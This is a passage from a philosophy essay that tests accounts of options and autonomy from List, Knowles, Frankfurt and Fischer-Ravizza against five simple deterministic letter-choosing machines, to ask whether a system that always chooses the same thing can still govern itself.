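More recent philosophers have replaced the conditional with a *disposition*, a standing tendency like the fragility of a glass. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, and a bilingual person who is speaking English is still able to speak French. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Free Will Demystified* (2004), treats the ability to choose otherwise as a bundle of such dispositions, including dispositions to revise beliefs in response to evidence and to form intentions in response to desires. This offers a reply to Lehrer, because the man with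 the aversion may lack some of the dispositions that choosing a sweet requires, and therefore lack the ability, even though he would take one if he chose it.

In *Masked Abilities and Compatibilism* (2008), Michael Fara holds that an agent is able to do something in certain circumstances if she has a disposition to do it when she tries in those circumstances. He stresses that something can *mask* a disposition without removing it. For example, a glass wrapped in thick packing is still fragile, even though it won't break when it falls.

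Perhaps the Blocked chooser has the option of emitting y and its backup masks that option. Its scoring part is disposed to send out y on inputs 3 and 4, but the backup stops the y. The comparison with the glass is imperfect because the packing is outside the glass, while the backup is part of the machine. The scoring part alone has a masked ability to emit y, but the whole box seems to have no such ability to mask, because it is built so that no y can leave.

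List thinks that being disposed to do something is not enough to show that one could do it on a particular occasion. A pianist may be disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly and yet freeze under the pressure of an audition. She still has the general ability, but it doesn't follow that she could have played the sonata at that moment. A similar worry applies to the Firm chooser. It is disposed to emit y, as we can see by removing x from the menu, but it is less clear that it has the option of emitting y when x is there.

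### List's three conditions and two levels

List, in *Free will, determinism, and chance*, calls his own view "compatibilist libertarianism". Like the libertarians about free will, he requires that more than one future really be open to the agent. Like the compatibilists, he holds that this is consistent with deterministic physics. He states the view as three conditions, which List applies to AI systems in the paper that contains the diner:

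- *Intentional agency*: the agent can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action that the agent could take.
- *Causal control*: the agent's intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions.

List argues in LSE's *The naturalistic case for free will part 2* (2019) that free will requires all three conditions, and that together they are enough, without any "further mysterious ingredient". On his view, if a person's brain alone causes their actions, and their intentions play no part, then they don't make their choices of their own free will.

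The third condition has an exact test. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would act that way in other similar circumstances with it. If we treat the winner of a comparison as a very simple intention, the Firm chooser passes. It would not have emitted x if x had not won, and it emits x whenever x wins. The Blocked chooser fails the first half of the test on every input, because it would have emitted x even if y had won. List could therefore exclude the Blocked chooser without appealing to options.

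Determinism threatens the second condition. List requires that it be possible for the agent to do otherwise, without weakening "could" to a conditional or a disposition, but he changes what we hold fixed when we ask what is possible. A system's physical state specifies every particle, while its *agent-level state* specifies only what a theory of behaviour would mention, such as the agent's beliefs, desires and large-scale surroundings. Many physical states can produce the same agent-level state, much as many arrangements of molecules can produce the same temperature.

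On input 2, the Flexible chooser scores both letters at 5, and a rule normally makes it emit x. Suppose we remove the rule and let a voltage difference between two wires settle ties, where the difference is too small to count as a difference in score. In microstate m₁, the voltage is slightly higher on x's wire and the machine emits x. In microstate m₂, it is slightly higher on y's wire and the machine emits y. The agent-level state s, which records that both letters are available and that each scores 5, is the same in both cases.

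| Description | Before the output | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, first history | m₁ | x |
| Physical, second history | m₂ | y |
| Agent level, first history | s | x |
| Agent level, second history | s | y |

At the physical level there is no branching, since m₁ always leads to x and m₂ always leads to y. In List's formal model, a mapping σ assigns an agent-level state to each physical state, and the possible agent-level histories are those that σ produces from the possible physical ones. Here σ(m₁) = σ(m₂) = s, so two agent-level histories coincide up to s and then divide, one leading to x and the other to y. List calls one history *accessible* from another at a given time if the two are identical up to that time, and something is possible at that time if it happens in at least one accessible history. So when the machine emitted x, it was also possible, at the agent level, for it to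 emit y.

The most common objection is that this only reflects our ignorance, since anyone who knew the voltages would know which letter was coming. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, a post for The Brains Blog, List replies that the objection merely repeats that the system is deterministic at the physical level, and that the system is not deterministic at the agent level because its agent-level state doesn't settle what happens next. Jesús Zamora objects in a comment on the post that when a weather map leaves open whether it will rain tomorrow, we conclude that the map is incomplete, not that the atmosphere has a choice.

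Several philosophers have raised the same worry. Peck argues in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that List is still committed to the kind of hypothetical notion of possibility he meant to leave behind. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a simple probabilistic model on assumptions to which he thinks List is committed, and argues that in this model physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the agent level. Others question why we should ignore physical detail. *Compatibilist libertarianism* uses an "atomic slit case" to argue that information from the physical level bears on what is possible for an agent. Knowles makes the point with two pieces of shiny metal, only one of which has the microscopic properties of gold. Those properties are clearly relevant to which piece someone is free to bend with his teeth.

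List's best defence is that we don't treat other higher-level facts in this way. Beliefs and desires don't appear in physics either, yet few people conclude that nobody has them. He argues that if the best theories of behaviour attribute several options to an agent, we should take the options as seriously as the beliefs. This is a reasonable argument for taking the agent level seriously, but it leaves open what belongs in an agent-level state, and whether a constant system has other options depends largely on that.

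### Whether the scores belong to the state

The scores in the altered Flexible chooser were tied, so a full description of them did not determine the output. The Firm chooser's scores are never tied. On input 2, for example, its agent-level state might record that both letters are available, that x scores 10 and that y scores 5. Unless the machine breaks down, every physical state that fits this description leads to x. There is no branching, so by List's definition y is impossible at the agent level as well as physically.

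Leaving the scores out of the description would not fix this. When List and Rabinowicz (2014) apply the same model to decision theory in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, they include the agent's utilities and subjective probabilities in its state at the time of decision. They also say that every feasible action corresponds to a branch and so counts as possible. It is hard to see how both statements can be true of a machine that always maximises its score. A branch on which the Firm chooser emits y while x scores higher would have to come from some physical history, and a working Firm chooser has no such history.

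List argues that human psychology doesn't determine what a person does. Ordinary theories of behaviour allow for weakness of will and for choices that go against a person's preferences. An agent's beliefs and desires may make one option the only rational one without making the others impossible. List therefore interprets Martin Luther's "I can do no other" to mean that Luther could have done otherwise, but only by betraying his values.

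List and Rabinowicz formalise this distinction with an *endorsement function*, which picks out the possible continuations of an agent's history that the agent endorses. In the decision-theoretic version, these are the ones that maximise expected utility. Free will then requires that the agent could have done otherwise and that it endorses what it does. It doesn't generally require that the agent could have done otherwise *with endorsement*, since the agent may endorse only one option. In *Two intuitions about free will*, Rabinowicz (2024) still thinks the proposal was on the right track, though he says it needs elaboration and its formal model needs revision.

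If we treat a top score as endorsement, the Firm chooser endorses only x on every input. The Flexible chooser endorses x on inputs 0 and 1, both letters on input 2, and y on inputs 3 and 4. On inputs 3 and 4, the Blocked chooser emits a letter it doesn't endorse. The distinction fits the claim, made by defenders of unused options, that y is there for the Firm chooser but never favoured. But it doesn't supply the missing branch, because it only sorts possibilities already in the model, and the Firm chooser's model contains just one once we include the scores.

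We could give the Firm chooser a branch by making it less reliable. Suppose that in one in a million of the physical states in which x scores 10 and y scores 5, a stray current makes the machine emit y. By List's definition, y is now possible at the agent level every time the machine is in that agent-level state, including when it emits x. List mentions a stricter test, which David Storrs-Fox suggested to him, that also requires that the agent would succeed in the action if it tried. The faulty machine passes this test too, since it would emit y if y scored higher. Yet the fault hardly seems to give the Firm chooser the alternative it needed for autonomy, because it only makes the machine emit y when the machine ranks y lower, much as Sanchis's random component would.

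List would presumably object that agent-level openness is not the same as randomness, since in the Brains Blog post he distinguishes indeterminism due to chance from indeterminism due to having several options available. But the formal model represents both a stray current and an available option as a fork, so it doesn't capture that distinction. He also concedes that if the best theory of human psychology turned out to be deterministic, it would refute the kind of free will he defends. We already have a complete and deterministic theory of the Firm chooser, and it includes the chooser's scores.

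Knowles thinks that List brings in preferences at the wrong stage. To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy from a van, we first list the flavours on sale, which are his options. Then we use his tastes, his parents' instructions and so on to work out which flavour he will pick. If we had already used his tastes to decide what counts as an option, we would have nothing left to compare the options by. Knowles adds that it would be strange if discovering that behaviour follows deterministic laws were a disaster for the behavioural sciences. Behavioural scientists would simply try to find out what the laws were.

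Knowles proposes that we leave the agent's will blank, including its values, aims, desires and intentions, and hold the rest of its situation fixed. An action is open to the agent if that fixed situation permits it. Knowles calls this *gap-agential possibility*. Physical abilities and non-volitional mental abilities count as part of the situation, because lacking them can stop someone from doing what she wills. On the conditional analysis, a walk is open to a woman whom hypnosis prevents from wanting to take one, because she would go if she wanted to. Knowles's account excludes the walk, because the hypnosis comes from outside her will.

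This works well for the machines if we let the scores stand in for the will. We leave the Firm chooser's scores blank and ask what the rest of the machine permits. Both letters are available and a working route leads from the comparison to each of them, so y is an option. The Fixed machine has no such route. In the Blocked chooser, the backup lies outside the scores and turns every y into x, so y is not an option. This seems the best way to make sense of an option that a deterministic system never takes, because it explains why the Firm chooser's strong preference for x doesn't stop y from being an option. Knowles doesn't claim that gap-agential possibility is enough for freedom. If a chemical reaction in outer space could go either way by chance, nothing outside anyone's will fixes how it goes, but nobody on Earth has a choice about it.

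The proposal requires a boundary around the will, and Lehrer's example of the sweets shows why that boundary is hard to draw. If the man's aversion is part of his will, we leave it blank and conclude that he could have taken a sweet. If it is an obstacle to his will, we hold it fixed and conclude that he couldn't. The same question arises for the Firm chooser's score of 10. A critic could add that the builder who entered that score did to the machine what the hypnotist did to the walker. One answer is that the hypnotist overrides an existing will, while the builder provides the only will the machine has ever had. That seems right, but it relies on a view about where a system's motives may come from, and we can't get that view by counting options.

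### Chess computers and thermostats

If having options is this easy, many simple devices may have them. List raises this objection to his own view with the example of a chess computer, which Sanchis had used against older models of free will. The computer makes the legal move that its objective function rates highest, so it sounds like an agent choosing among alternatives. But we can also describe it as a system whose states are board positions, with a rule that assigns the next position to each one. This description predicts the same moves without mentioning goals, options or choices. Similarly, we can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating, or that a strip of metal bends and closes a switch.

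List answers that we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a choice-maker explains its behavior clearly better than not doing so. He thinks the mechanical description of the thermostat and the chess computer is perfectly workable and by some standards simpler. For human beings, we often have no workable alternative to explanations in terms of choice. He says the same could be true of an AI system if it were so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals was infeasible in practice.

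The thermostat is an easy case, but the chess computer is less clear. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to write out each one with the position that follows it. In practice we would state the rule as "the computer makes the move with the highest rating", and List admits in a footnote that someone could then argue that we haven't eliminated the language of choice.

It is also odd to make a system's options depend on what is feasible for us. As our tools for describing mechanisms improved, systems would appear to lose options without changing. List can reply that he treats a good explanation as evidence of a capacity, not as the capacity itself, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On that reading, we might discover with better tools that we had been wrong about a system, but the system would not have lost any options.

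Constant systems do badly by this standard because a shorter description is always available. "It emits x" covers the Firm chooser's whole record. If we also want to cover what happens when someone changes the menu, we can say "it emits x if x is available and y otherwise", which still doesn't mention scores. The Flexible chooser needs only a slightly longer rule. Even the diner's record of drinks has a short description. To show that it is better to explain him as a chooser, we need to look beyond the record, for example to what he would order if the restaurant ran out of everything except wine, or to what he says about his reasons. A constant system could therefore have options even if someone who had seen only its outputs had no good reason to say so.

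### The five machines

The accounts disagree about the machines more than one might expect. In the table, the column for List includes the scores in the agent-level state, but the column for Knowles leaves them blank.

| Machine | Empowerment | Would y come out if y won? | Is y possible for List, given the scores? | Is y possible for Knowles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 0 bits | No | No | No |
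| Table machine | 1 bit | Nothing to win | No | No will to leave blank |
| Flexible chooser | 1 bit | Yes | Only on inputs 3 and 4 | Yes |
| Firm chooser | 1 bit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blocked chooser | 0 bits | No | No | No |

List also requires that explaining a system as a chooser be clearly better than explaining it in other ways. All five devices would fail this test because each has a short mechanical description. That is a sensible verdict on whether such simple devices have free will, but it doesn't settle which of them has the right structure of options, which is the question we are comparing them to answer.

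The Fixed machine fails on every account because it cannot produce y. The Table machine can produce both letters, but it has no choice between them because nothing in it considers either one. The Flexible chooser meets the requirement of having another option if we set out the options before we look at the scores. If we look at the scores first, it has only one possible output on each input and meets the requirement no better than the Firm chooser does. This is a further reason to prefer Knowles's order.

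On that order, the Firm chooser also has two options, and always emitting x doesn't count against it. It may still lack something that autonomy requires. If its score of 10 were more like a phobia than a preference, having a second option would add little to its autonomy.

The Blocked chooser has only one option, at least if the backup is part of the machine, so it isn't autonomous if autonomy requires another option. This seems right on inputs 3 and 4, where the backup overrules the machine's own comparison. It is harder to accept on inputs 0, 1 and 2, where the backup does nothing and the Blocked chooser runs the same comparison as the Flexible chooser, reaches the same winner and emits the same letter. Anyone who holds this view has to say that the Flexible chooser can govern itself on those inputs and the Blocked chooser can't, because of a part that played no role in what either did.

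## The view that autonomy does not require other options

It seems odd that whether the Blocked chooser governs itself on inputs 0, 1 and 2 should depend on an idle backup. The third account of autonomy avoids this result because it considers only where a system's conduct comes from. If an output comes from the system's own evaluation in the right way, the system governs itself in producing it, even if it could not have produced anything else. People who hold this view disagree about what counts as the right way.

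### Locke's locked room

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagines that someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has been longing to see. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays, not knowing that he can't leave. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man stays voluntarily. But he denies that the man is at liberty, because he defines liberty as the power to do something or not do it, as one's mind directs.

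People who act as they prefer can usually also act otherwise, but the man in Locke's example cannot. He governs himself if self-government means acting as one prefers, but not if it requires liberty in Locke's sense. The example alone gives us no reason to favor either account.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) distinguishes staying in the room from deciding to stay. The man couldn't avoid staying, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door. If we give him credit or blame for anything, it is for the decision, which he could have made differently.

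The Blocked chooser is similar. Its backup prevents any output except x but doesn't affect the comparison, so the machine can still decide on either letter. A convincing example of autonomy without other options would have to allow only one decision as well as only one output.

### Frankfurt's example

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have acted differently. He starts with Jones, who has already decided to do something when another person threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, we excuse him. If he acts only because of his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks we should hold him responsible, even though he could not have resisted the threat.

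One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example:

1. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but prefers not to show his hand unless he has to.
2. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He is an excellent judge of what Jones is going to decide.
3. If Jones is going to decide against the action, Black will make him decide in favour of it and carry it out. He might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain.
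4. Jones decides in favour for reasons of his own, so Black does nothing.

Jones couldn't have decided or acted otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because removing Black would not change what Jones did or why he did it. Frankfurt thinks that a fact that does not help explain an action should have no weight when we assess responsibility for it. His replacement principle is that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

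Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine could replace Black, as could natural forces with no design behind them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give a more ordinary example, in which a learner called Sally steers right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor is happy with this, and would have turned the car right himself if she had begun to steer it anywhere else.

We can apply Frankfurt's subtraction to the Blocked chooser. If we remove the backup on input 0, 1 or 2, the machine outputs the same letter as a result of the same comparison. If we remove it on input 3 or 4, the output changes from x to y. So the backup is irrelevant to what the machine does on the first three inputs and explains what it does on the other two.

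The match with Jones isn't exact, because Black would have changed Jones's decision, while the backup changes only the output. For a closer match, we can replace the backup with a sensor that reads the input first. On inputs 3 and 4, the sensor adds 5 to x's score before the comparison, so x wins by 10 to 6 or 10 to 7. On the other inputs it does nothing. With the sensor, y can no longer win the comparison, but on inputs 0, 1 and 2 we could still remove the sensor without changing how the machine selects x.

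### Objections to Frankfurt's example

Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always have twitched before he decided one way and never before he decided the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet use this detail to argue that the case doesn't clearly show Jones to be responsible while lacking an alternative. If the sign determines Jones's decision, or accompanies something that does, then an earlier cause has already fixed the decision, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign leaves the decision open, Jones has an alternative, because he can still decide the other way after Black has seen the sign and chosen not to intervene.

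Fischer replies to the first half of the dilemma by granting, for the sake of argument, that Jones isn't responsible if the sign determines his decision. But Black isn't the reason Jones isn't responsible, since Black only watches. So Black doesn't affect Jones's responsibility by removing his alternatives.

Others, including Derk Pereboom, try to build a better example for the second half. Pereboom imagines that Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. Joe will change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and even then he might not. Whether one occurs is not determined. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make Joe claim the deduction if it detected such a reason. None occurs, and Joe claims the deduction while the device stays idle. The device reacts to something that must happen before Joe could choose otherwise but that doesn't settle what he will do,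 so he can't choose otherwise without first setting it off.

David Hunt instead imagines that Jones decides by an undetermined process in his brain, but something has blocked every neural pathway that would have led to a different decision. The process never reaches these blocks. Critics answer that a brain with only one open pathway looks very much like a brain whose decision is determined.

This dispute matters a great deal for anyone who believes that human choices are undetermined, but less for the five machines, which are all deterministic. Someone who thinks determinism excludes self-government must already deny that any of them is autonomous, including the Flexible chooser, so their objection is not specific to constant systems. The Blocked chooser avoids the dilemma because its backup acts on the result of the comparison and doesn't need a sign, but this makes it more like Locke's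 prisoner than like Jones.

Some compatibilists are also unconvinced. Kadri Vihvelin argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that the case of Jones and Black gives people who hold the commonsense view that responsibility requires alternatives no good reason to abandon it. She and Michael Fara can say that Jones keeps his general ability to decide otherwise, since a device that only monitors his brain doesn't take away any of his skills. Defenders of Frankfurt reply that the question of whether Jones could have done otherwise is usually about his actual circumstances, in which he couldn't.

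Another objection is that Frankfurt's examples never remove every alternative. In a common version, Jones votes for a Republican, and Black would have made him do so if he had leaned towards the Democrat. Jones couldn't have avoided voting Republican, but he could have avoided doing it *on his own*. Fischer calls these small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that having this one could make Jones responsible for his actual vote, since taking it would have made him Black's puppet. Defenders of the flicker respond that Jones would then have refrained from making the decision himself, which is a way of doing otherwise.

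Fischer's reply works less well for the Blocked chooser. When y wins inside it, the machine's own scoring has produced that result, and nothing has taken control of the scoring. So one could argue that the machine has a second option because it has two possible decisions, even though it has only one possible output. But this doesn't explain why the output on input 0 would be less the machine's own than the Flexible chooser's output on the same input. The argument also doesn't apply to the version with the sensor, where x always wins.

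### From responsibility to autonomy

Frankfurt was arguing about moral responsibility, not autonomy, so his conclusion doesn't apply to autonomy without a further premise. The simplest way to supply one is as follows:

1. Jones is responsible for his action although he had no alternative.
2. Anyone who is responsible for an action governed himself in doing it.
3. Therefore, governing oneself does not require an alternative.

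The second premise is too strong. Suppose Tom gets drunk, knowing that drink makes him violent, and can't stop himself from punching someone. We blame Tom for the punch because he chose to drink, even though he was hardly governing himself when he threw it. The premise is more plausible if we restrict it to actions for which someone is directly responsible, and not responsible because of something he did earlier. Jones seems to be directly responsible for what he does. Greenspan describes the people in Frankfurt's original examples as acting with full freedom, on decisions they make for their own reasons.

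This argument still doesn't help with machines. List points out that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as whatever free will requires. Nobody praises or blames the Firm chooser for an x, so we can't find out whether it governs itself by asking whether it is responsible.

We can improve the argument by leaving responsibility out, since Frankfurt's subtraction concerns what explains an action, not blame. The third account needs the premise that whether a system governs itself depends only on what explains its conduct. If that is true, a circumstance that explains none of the system's conduct can't take its self-government away. Marina Oshana would reject the premise because she thinks autonomy also depends on a person's circumstances, and so would Raz. They could say that Locke's prisoner is fully responsible for his decision to stay, yet has no control over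 where he spends the evening. I see no way to refute either side. The premise fits the idea that autonomy is a feature of particular acts, while Oshana and Raz are thinking about whole lives.

Frankfurt later made a stronger claim. According to *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, a chapter that argues against him, he holds that our will would be too empty to be autonomous if there were no personal limits on what we could care about. If he is right, being unable to choose certain things is part of what makes a person autonomous. The chapter argues instead that autonomy requires some freedom in how we come to care about things.

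### Endorsement

Removing Black from the example shows that he contributed nothing to Jones's decision, but it doesn't explain what made the decision Jones's own. Frankfurt gave an answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He begins with *first-order desires*, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Sider explains in the handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that a person's *will* is the desire that actually produces the action, and that a *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

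Frankfurt illustrates this with drug addicts. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, and when he does, he acts against his will. A willing addict is glad to have the desire and wants to act on it. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get the desire back if a desire to abstain took over. A *wanton* addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. All three take the drug, and perhaps none could have abstained, but the willing addict has the best claim to be acting as he wants to.

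The addiction still moves the willing addict to take the drug, so one might hesitate to call him responsible. Frankfurt later described an addict who doesn't know he is addicted and takes the drug because he expects to enjoy it. The addiction would have forced him to take the drug if he had decided not to, but it stays dormant. This case has the same structure as Frankfurt's earlier example, with the addiction in place of Black.

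Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, gives a less demanding account of endorsement. We *identify* with a desire when we accept it as expressing what we really want, and we usually do this without noticing. A desire we reject may still make us act, but Frankfurt compares its power to a tyrant's. He thinks small children and other animals simply follow whichever impulse is most insistent, though they may still behave intelligently, as an insect does when it dodges a swatting hand.

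The choosers are wantons by this standard because they output whatever has the highest score and have no attitude for or against having those scores. We could easily add something that resembles endorsement, such as a part that resets the Firm chooser's score for x to 10 whenever someone lowers it, much as the willing addict would restore his desire. But this part would only hold a number at a set value, as a thermostat does with temperature, and it seems very unlikely to make the machine self-governing. Perhaps a second-order state counts as endorsement only in a system that can consider its desires and might reject some of them.

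A similar difficulty arises with people. If a hypnotist can implant a desire for a drug, presumably he can also implant a desire to have that desire. The second desire isn't automatically the person's own just because it is about the first. Frankfurt could also require the person to endorse the second desire through a third-order desire, but then we could ask the same question about that one.

### What a person cannot bring herself to do

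The willing addict endorses a compulsion that comes from his addiction, but a compulsion can also come from what a person cares about. Frankfurt calls this *volitional necessity*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frankfurt (1982), *The importance of what we care about*. Most people couldn't torture someone for any amount of money. They have the strength and understand the proposal, but can't bring themselves to accept it. According to *Book Review*, a summary of Frankfurt's essays, a person in this position doesn't usually feel that something has overcome her will.

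We left open whether the Firm chooser's fixed score for x was more like a firm preference or more like the phobia of Lehrer's man who couldn't choose a red sweet. Frankfurt's idea of volitional necessity helps here because it separates the two by the person's attitude to the aversion. The phobia is an obstacle for a man who wishes he could eat the sweets, while someone who can't torture for money wouldn't want to be able to. The Firm chooser has no attitude to its score, so by this criterion the score is neither a phobia nor something it cares about.

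The standard example of volitional necessity is Martin Luther. When the emperor Charles V ordered him to recant his criticisms of the Church, Luther refused, and according to tradition he said, "Here I stand. I can do no other." If we admire him for this, we can reconcile our admiration with what he said in at least three ways.

Daniel Dennett accepts Luther's claim that he could not recant. On Dennett's reading, Luther's conscience left him no alternative, but his refusal was still free because he was its author. This explains why we may admire Luther more for being unable to recant.

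Kane agrees that Luther had no alternative at that moment but looks for one earlier. If Luther's character made recanting impossible, he is responsible because he formed that character through earlier choices that could have gone the other way. We treat drunken Tom the same way. But this explanation requires Luther to have had at least a rough idea of how those choices would shape him, and people often have no such idea when they form their habits.

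List thinks that Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his values. On this reading, Luther's refusal was a genuine choice.

On Dennett's reading, an unbeatable score for x needn't count against the Firm chooser's autonomy. On List's reading, y is an option that the machine always ranks lower, although we saw that it is hard to include y as an option in his formal model. On Kane's reading, we have to look at the machine's history, in which the builder entered the score and the machine made no earlier choices.

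We could build a machine with the kind of history Kane has in mind. It starts with the Flexible chooser's scores, breaks ties at random and adds 1 to x's score each time it emits x. Suppose it receives input 2 several times in a row. The first time, both letters score 5 and a random draw selects x. x then scores higher, so the machine keeps selecting it, and after four more x's its score is 10. The machine now behaves like a Firm chooser because of its own past outputs. But a single random draw gave x its lead, and the machine had no more control over that draw than it would have had over a score its builder entered. A defender of Kane's reading has to explain why Luther's earlier choices were more truly his own than that draw was the machine's.

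### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza offer an account that doesn't depend on a person's attitudes to their own desires. They distinguish *regulative control*, which requires alternatives, from *guidance control*, which a person can have without them. In their example, Sally has guidance control of a car when she steers it to the right, even though her driving instructor would have prevented her from steering it anywhere else.

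To decide whether someone has guidance control, we first identify the mechanism that actually produced the action. For Jones, this is his ordinary deliberation, without Black's intervention. We then keep that mechanism the same and ask what it would lead him to do if the reasons were different. Jones's deliberation is *reasons-responsive* if there is a situation in which the reasons to vote for the Democrat are stronger and, deliberating in the same way, he recognises this and votes for the Democrat. Jones need not be able to bring that situation about, and we ignore what Black would do in it.

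For the choosers, we can treat the input as a reason for y, since a higher input adds to y's score. On input 0, the Blocked chooser's comparison is the mechanism that actually produces x. This mechanism is responsive because y wins the comparison if we give it a 3 or a 4, even though the whole machine could only have emitted x. On input 3, the mechanism that actually produces x includes the backup. This mechanism isn't responsive because the backup would turn any winner into x.

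The Firm chooser's comparison never favours y on inputs from 0 to 4, but if we widened its input slot and entered an 8, y would score 11 and beat x. The comparison is always sensitive to the input, but its normal inputs don't provide a strong enough reason for y. List's diner may be similar, since he might order wine if someone offered to give a large sum to charity for each glass.

The Table machine's output also changes with its input, but nothing in the machine weighs the input in favour of either letter. If a 3 is a reason for y, the builder took it into account when writing the list. An account of reasons-responsiveness must therefore require that the mechanism treats something as a reason, not only that its output would change with its input. The comparisons in the choosers meet this requirement at best in a very weak sense.

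Like the previous view, Fischer and Ravizza's account depends on what would happen in situations that may never arise. The previous view considers what the whole system could do in its actual situation, while Fischer and Ravizza consider what one part of the system would do in other situations, whether or not the rest of the system would block the result. So even if we don't require alternatives, we still need to know about much more than what actually happened.

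We also need to decide which parts of the machine belong to the mechanism. If we counted the Blocked chooser's backup as part of the mechanism on every input, the machine would never be responsive. Frankfurt's subtraction gives us a reason to leave the backup out on inputs 0, 1 and 2, because removing it there doesn't change how the machine produces its output. In another machine, the comparison and the backup might share components, which would make it less clear what to remove.

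Omissions are harder to explain on this account. Suppose Bob sees a robbery from his window and decides not to call the police because it is too much trouble. He doesn't know that every phone in the city is dead. We can blame him for not trying to call, but it seems wrong to blame him for not calling. Fischer and Ravizza once concluded that responsibility for not doing something does require the ability to do it, and Fischer suggested that this is because an omission gives a person nothing to guide. Sen's fasting person fits this idea well, since fasting is an omission and it seems to matter that she could have eaten.

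Fischer and Ravizza later withdrew the claim that actions and omissions differ in this way, perhaps because of cases like the following. A lifeguard doesn't even consider saving a swimmer because he is lazy and indifferent. If he had considered it, a fear he doesn't know he has would have paralysed him. He couldn't have saved the swimmer, but he still seems responsible for not doing so. The distinction would also be awkward for our machines, which have only two letters. Whenever the Blocked chooser emits x, it also doesn't emit y, and it would be strange if it governed itself in emitting x but not in not emitting y.

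### Scores that a builder has set

If autonomy depends on where conduct comes from, we can ask why we should trace it back only as far as the machine's comparison. The Firm chooser emits x because x scores 10, and x scores 10 because its builder chose that number.

Frankfurt's subtraction doesn't answer this objection. Neither Black nor the Blocked chooser's idle backup affects the output, but the builder's choice affects it greatly. Without that choice, the Firm chooser has no score for x. Fischer made a related point in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), arguing that Frankfurt had shown that responsibility doesn't require control over alternatives, but not that responsibility is consistent with determinism. A determining cause actually produces the action, whereas Black does not intervene.

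Some philosophers conclude that nobody is the source of an action if earlier events made it inevitable. Times Higher Education's *Luck swallows everything* describes how strange it seems to call an agent free when events before its birth determined everything it will ever do. Thomas Reid made a similar point in 1788 about Cato, whom people called good because he could not be otherwise. Reid said this was praise for Cato's constitution, "which was no more the work of Cato, than his existence". We could say the same about the Firm chooser's score.

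Frankfurt rejects the assumption behind Reid's remark. He argues that our responsibility for our characters depends on whether we take responsibility for them, not on whether we helped to cause them, as Aristotle thought. Scanlon mentions another possibility, that a desire belongs to a person because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, even if she never freely adopted it. List adds that free will would be impossible if it required control over everything that shaped one's personality, and that judges don't expect anyone to have such control.

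These replies show that we can't deny a system autonomy just because its scores came from somewhere else, unless we are willing to deny it to people for the same reason. But the Firm chooser still can't take responsibility for its score, as Frankfurt requires, and its score isn't part of a wider set of concerns. A more complex machine might meet both conditions, and then it would matter much less that a builder had supplied its original values.

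I also doubt it matters that the builder is a person with plans of his own. If pieces of scrap metal fell together by chance and formed an exact copy of the Firm chooser, the copy wouldn't carry out anyone's plan, but it would compute the same scores and emit x for the same reasons. I find it hard to believe that the copy would govern itself and the original wouldn't. If they are equally autonomous, the objection is really that neither machine chose its own scores, and people are no better off in that respect.

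If the builder adjusts the score every morning so that x will win that day, we have good reason to say the machine carries out his decisions. He has less control over later outputs if he enters the score once and leaves it alone, although he could still foresee every output of a machine as simple as the Firm chooser.

### Verdicts on the five machines

None of the machines, including the Flexible chooser, can identify with its scores or reject them. If autonomy requires this ability, none of them is autonomous, however often it emits x. The table therefore uses the less demanding test of whether the output comes from a comparison that would respond to different reasons.

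| Machine | What produces x? | Would it respond to a strong enough reason for y? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | A part that can only produce x | No |
| Table machine | An entry in a list | The output changes, but the machine weighs nothing |
| Flexible chooser | Its comparison | Yes |
| Firm chooser | Its comparison | Yes, but no input from 0 to 4 is strong enough |
| Blocked chooser, inputs 0 to 2 | Its comparison | Yes, if we leave out the idle backup |
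| Blocked chooser, inputs 3 and 4 | Its backup | No |

This account doesn't require other options, but it does require a system's output to come from an evaluation. The Fixed machine is not autonomous because it evaluates nothing. The Table machine fails for the same reason, even though its output varies.

The Flexible chooser and the Firm chooser both have a very simple form of the right structure. The Firm chooser's constant output doesn't count against it, and we reached the same conclusion when we required other options and left its scores blank.

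The two accounts disagree about the Blocked chooser. If autonomy requires another option, the machine is never autonomous, because it can't emit y. If autonomy depends on where the output comes from, then on inputs 0, 1 and 2 the Blocked chooser has as good a claim to autonomy as the Flexible chooser does, but it has none on inputs 3 and 4, where its own comparison favours y and the backup makes it emit x.

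## What a record of past choices can show

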